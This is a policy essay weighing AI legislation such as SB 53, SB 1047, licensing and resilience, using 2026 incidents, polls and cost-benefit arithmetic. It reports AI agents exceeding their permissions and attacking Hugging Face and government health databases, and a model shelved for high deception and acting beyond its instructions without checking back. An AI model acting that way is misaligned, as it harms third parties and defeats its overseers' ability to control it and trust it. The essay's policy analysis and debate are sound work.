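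Secrecy is a bigger weakness, because nobody can sue over an incident they don't know about. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it allegedly admitted to the state's investigators. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state is right, the attorney general, despite having subpoena power, still lacked the details of most of these incidents four months after a notorious attack. A general duty to report would have required OpenAI to provide those details without being asked, whereas SB 53 mostly would not have, because of its injury requirement.

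The Trump administration seems to have noticed the same gap. In October, a federal task force co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced that AI companies must give immediate notice of incidents and remedy them, Curi reports. But officials who can announce such a mandate can also drop it, or enforce it most strictly against companies they dislike. Anthropic has warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and OpenAI complains that California singled it out. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but a statute that gave all large developers the same duties would largely address both complaints. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company wants "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

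### Developers that hold back their own models

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

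This case is a good example for opponents of legislation, because OpenAI did almost everything a regulator could have asked. It found the problem in its own tests, gave up a launch that would have earned it money, and in November released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's comparison.

But the Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it, and the model failed a standard that OpenAI set itself and can lower. OpenAI also shelved the model two months after the break-in, while the FTC was investigating and in the month California announced an investigation. A company that expects to face regulators and judges may behave better than one that doesn't, so the episode is weak evidence of what developers would do without legal pressure.

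Canceling a release also doesn't stop a company from running the model internally, and internal use led to the attack on Hugging Face. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" its usual protections when it trains models and experiments with them.

One company's restraint also doesn't bind its competitors. A legal minimum would matter most for the developers at the bottom of Gray Swan's table, who have shown the least sign of setting one for themselves. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't set a minimum, because both let developers write their own standards.

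The record from 2024 is mixed too. An opinion article published by CalMatters (2024) accused the companies of lobbying against a bill that would have turned their own verbal commitments into law. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI suggested companies would leave California and insisted that Congress should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. Senator Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument", because the bill would have covered anyone offering services to Californians. Anthropic objected that an early version would have let the attorney general sue for negligence even if no disaster had occurred. None of this proves that the promises were insincere, since a company can mean to keep a promise and still not want to defend its conduct in court. But more than two years later, Congress had not passed the national law that OpenAI said it preferred.

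### Rules for uses or rules for models

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, thinks laws like SB 1047 regulate AI models when they should regulate applications. He compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and that if motor makers were held liable for every bomb, they would stop making useful motors. In an article for Time, Ng urged California to pay for research into still unidentified harms from AI and "then target its harmful applications". Newsom made a milder version of this argument when he complained that SB 1047 ignored where a model was used.

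Unlike a motor, which does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine, an AI model can act before it has any application. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when their main model had none. If a model tends to exceed its permissions, every product built on it may have the same fault, and a hospital that buys one can't retrain the model. Aviation regulators handle a similar problem by checking both the part and the whole. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration approves an engine's design separately from the aircraft that will carry it.

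The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Ng on liability in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, pointing out that people take liability lawsuits for granted with cars, airplanes and medicine. That is true of defective products but less true of products that customers deliberately misuse. A carmaker isn't normally liable when a driver runs somebody over on purpose. Ng feared that developers would have to answer for what other people did with their models. The bill's standard of reasonable care would have limited that danger, but in 2024 nobody could say what care a court would expect from the maker of such a general tool.

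Ng's approach works well for a lot of misuse. If a bank uses a model to turn down loan applicants because of their race, the regulator should act against the bank. But a legislature can regulate both uses and models, as the EU's AI Act does.

### Small companies and open models

Fortune (2024) listed SB 1047's opponents that July as large technology companies, venture capitalists, startups and open-source groups, along with Ng, Yann LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes one critic calling the bill "a play for regulatory capture", meaning that large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Compliance costs can have that effect even if nobody intends it, because a company with a large legal team can handle new paperwork more easily than a small company can.

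The laws largely exempt small companies. An opinion article in the Santa Monica Daily Press replied that SB 1047 covered only companies spending enormous sums, because of the bill's cost condition. SB 53 dropped that condition but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. A startup that trained a very large model would still have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents. The laws therefore most affect a handful of rich companies, which is the opposite of the usual pattern of regulatory capture.

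Li was concerned about indirect effects, which the thresholds don't remove. Universities and startups seldom train giant models, but they build on models that large companies give away. If a large developer were held responsible for what others did with its model, or had to be able to shut down every copy, it might stop releasing weights. SB 1047's final text didn't require developers to shut down copies they didn't control, but it would still have held them responsible for cheaply modified copies. SB 53 avoids the problem by creating no new liability for harm. Li later helped lead the working group that recommended more disclosure, which suggests that rules like those in SB 53 weren't her main worry.

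The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made a fair point that a computing threshold becomes outdated quickly. As computing power gets cheaper, more small companies will be able to cross it, especially the EU's lower threshold, which California's AB 1 would adopt.

Small companies have the most to fear from licensing. An established developer could spread the cost of a license under the Sanders–Casar bill, or of a license and insurance under Khanna's plan, over a billion users, while a new competitor would have to pay before it had any. That disadvantage may be acceptable if it helps prevent an irreversible disaster, but supporters of licensing should count it among the drawbacks.

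### Attention to present harms

When the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two coauthors replied that it focused on imaginary dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing to people. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The software was under human control, but the officers trusted it too much, so a law about models evading their developers would not have helped him.

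Other critics add that talk of superhuman machines benefits the people who sell AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) advised lawmakers to look for motives such as business revenue and national security behind competing accounts of AI risk. This is sensible advice, but a self-interested warning can still be true. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect the industry's leaders of serving themselves but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

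Whether one concern crowds out another is partly an empirical question. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but not less worried about present harms. Legislatures may respond differently from readers because they have limited hearings and staff. California's legislature still worked on several issues at once, since Newsom signed more than a dozen other bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047.

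Loss of control is also now a present concern as well as a future one. Archer (2026) argues in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the systems are not rebelling but still pose risks. The California Attorney General likewise dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about the Hugging Face attack and blames ordinary carelessness. The state says that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. People whose medical records were in those databases have reason to complain now, whatever they think about superintelligence.

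The objection does succeed against the wording of some laws. SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk does not cover discrimination, however widespread. A legislator who passed SB 53 and considered AI dealt with would have done nothing to help Robert Williams.

### Which humans would be in control

A government that wanted to watch all its citizens would need AI systems that did exactly what it told them, so perfect control would make it more dangerous. Past rulers have had to rely on soldiers, clerks and police officers, some of whom refused orders, leaked documents or worked slowly. An obedient machine would do none of these things. Laws that require "human control" without specifying which humans might therefore protect the public from uncontrolled AI while making AI more useful to such a government.

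The same applies to companies. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that the dominant vision of AI, large autonomous systems that outperform people, tends to concentrate power in "an engineering elite". They prefer systems that add to human creativity and cooperation. SB 53 does little to address this concern, because the control it protects belongs mostly to the developer.

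In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give such systems decision-making power, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic responded that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

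Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic, so their remarks also promoted their own companies.

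Amodei's distinction is useful, but many decisions fall in between. An AI system that sets bail or allocates hospital beds is both completing a task and governing people. A better guide is whether the people affected can take the decision back, and through whom. A city can dismiss a contractor whose software runs its traffic lights. If a model's developer were the only one who could correct its decisions about bail, the developer would hold a power that voters normally give to judges and legislators.

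This is a reason to divide power over AI systems rather than to prefer systems that nobody controls, which wouldn't answer to voters either. A law can let one body evaluate models, require a second body's approval for a shutdown, protect employees who report abuses, and require enough disclosure for journalists to follow what happens. Legislation is one of the few ways to do this, since without it control goes by default to whoever owns the computers. But a law that gives one official wide powers and little supervision would make the problem worse.

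### Resilience as the alternative

Some researchers accept much of what AI companies forecast about capability but doubt that policy should center on restraining models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plot opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organizations need to change.

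Many AI executives score high on transformation and low on bottlenecks, expecting superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. According to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view and therefore focus on slowing AI down. People who score the other way try to protect existing institutions from AI, which sometimes does harm, as when they resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The three researchers have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to work in the neglected quadrant, where people take both transformation and bottlenecks seriously.

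They propose reforming institutions so that, for example, drug regulators can test AI-designed medicines faster without abandoning safety. They also propose many layers of defense, with alignment as only one of them, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, a society's ability to absorb damage and recover, the most neglected layer. To build it, a hospital could practice working for a day without its AI systems, and a power company could keep staff who can run the grid by hand.

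The need for resilience is clear from *Load-Bearing*, in which Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. Resilience also has an advantage over most AI laws because it protects against failures whatever their cause. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer whether a rogue agent, a criminal or a faulty update disables them.

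But if AI adoption is slow because organizations take years to change their procedures, as Kapoor and colleagues believe, those organizations will also take years to become resilient, while a startup can connect an agent to the internet in an afternoon. Resilience also doesn't help after a disaster from which nobody can recover. And it makes the people who face a danger pay for protection, rather than the people who create it. The California Attorney General objects to this, writing that businesses and the public "should not be forced" to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments.

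In practice, preparing for incidents works better alongside legislation than in place of it. Few hospitals will pay for drills they hope never to need unless someone requires or funds them. Defenders also need incident reports to learn what went wrong elsewhere.

### Weighing costs when the odds are in dispute

Cost-benefit analysis is useful even though experts differ widely on how likely an AI disaster is, because analysts can instead calculate how likely a disaster would have to be for a given law to be worth its cost.

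Suppose a disaster would cost *L*, and a law would cost *C* a year and remove a fraction *r* of the yearly risk. If the yearly chance of the disaster is *p*, the law prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L* each year. It breaks even when this equals *C*, so the break-even chance is *C* / (*r* × *L*). The numbers below are illustrative, and the disaster costs $1 trillion in both cases.

| | Reporting law | Pause in development |
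| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | $100 million | $100 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | 2% | 50% |
| Break-even chance of disaster per year | 0.5% | 20% |

With these numbers, a person who puts the yearly chance at 1% and a person who puts it at 10% should both support the reporting law and oppose the pause, even though they disagree about the odds. A skeptic who says 0.1% should oppose both measures, so the remaining dispute is whether the chance is above or below 0.5%.

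The least certain number is usually *r*, because nobody knows how much a law would help. If the reporting law removed only 0.5% of the risk, its break-even chance would rise to 2%, and the person who said 1% would no longer support it. A badly designed law might increase the risk, for example by moving research to a country with less careful developers. The formula also leaves out one of the main benefits of reporting, better estimates of *p*. That favors starting with cheap measures that produce information and are easy for a legislature to reverse.

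Cost-benefit analysis is unreliable when the risk is extinction. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts eight billion deaths at about $100 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that loss is worth about $100 billion, so the formula would approve almost any measure that removed it, however weak the evidence. Some people accept this conclusion. Others object that when the stakes are enormous and the probability is a guess, the result only restates the guess. Legislators can avoid this dispute by first asking whether a law would be worth having for protection against ordinary disasters alone. Cheap reporting duties may well pass that test, but a permanent ban is much less likely to.

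### What public opinion can justify

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults took that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data cites the Quinnipiac poll in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, which compares five surveys and finds this pattern in each.

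These numbers don't show that the danger is real. Most respondents have never watched an agent work through a task, and 73% of the public can be wrong about a technical question. People can also be very concerned about a danger they think is unlikely.

The public is entitled to decide how much risk to accept, and in exchange for what. Engineers can estimate the chance that a dam will fail, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the town below should accept. A handful of companies now make that choice about AI for everyone else, so large, bipartisan majority support for safety laws gives legislators good democratic grounds for taking part in it. That support also weakens the claim that these laws are the project of a small group of enthusiasts.

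The polls are much less helpful in choosing between bills. Respondents who say "too fast" could just as easily be worried about unemployment, fake videos or electricity prices as about losing control, and their answer is equally consistent with a reporting law, a waiting period and a ban. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America, which will make a common limit harder to negotiate. People also usually favour caution more when a question omits the downsides, so a legislator who wants to know whether voters would wait an extra year for a new medicine in return for a smaller chance of disaster will have to ask them directly.
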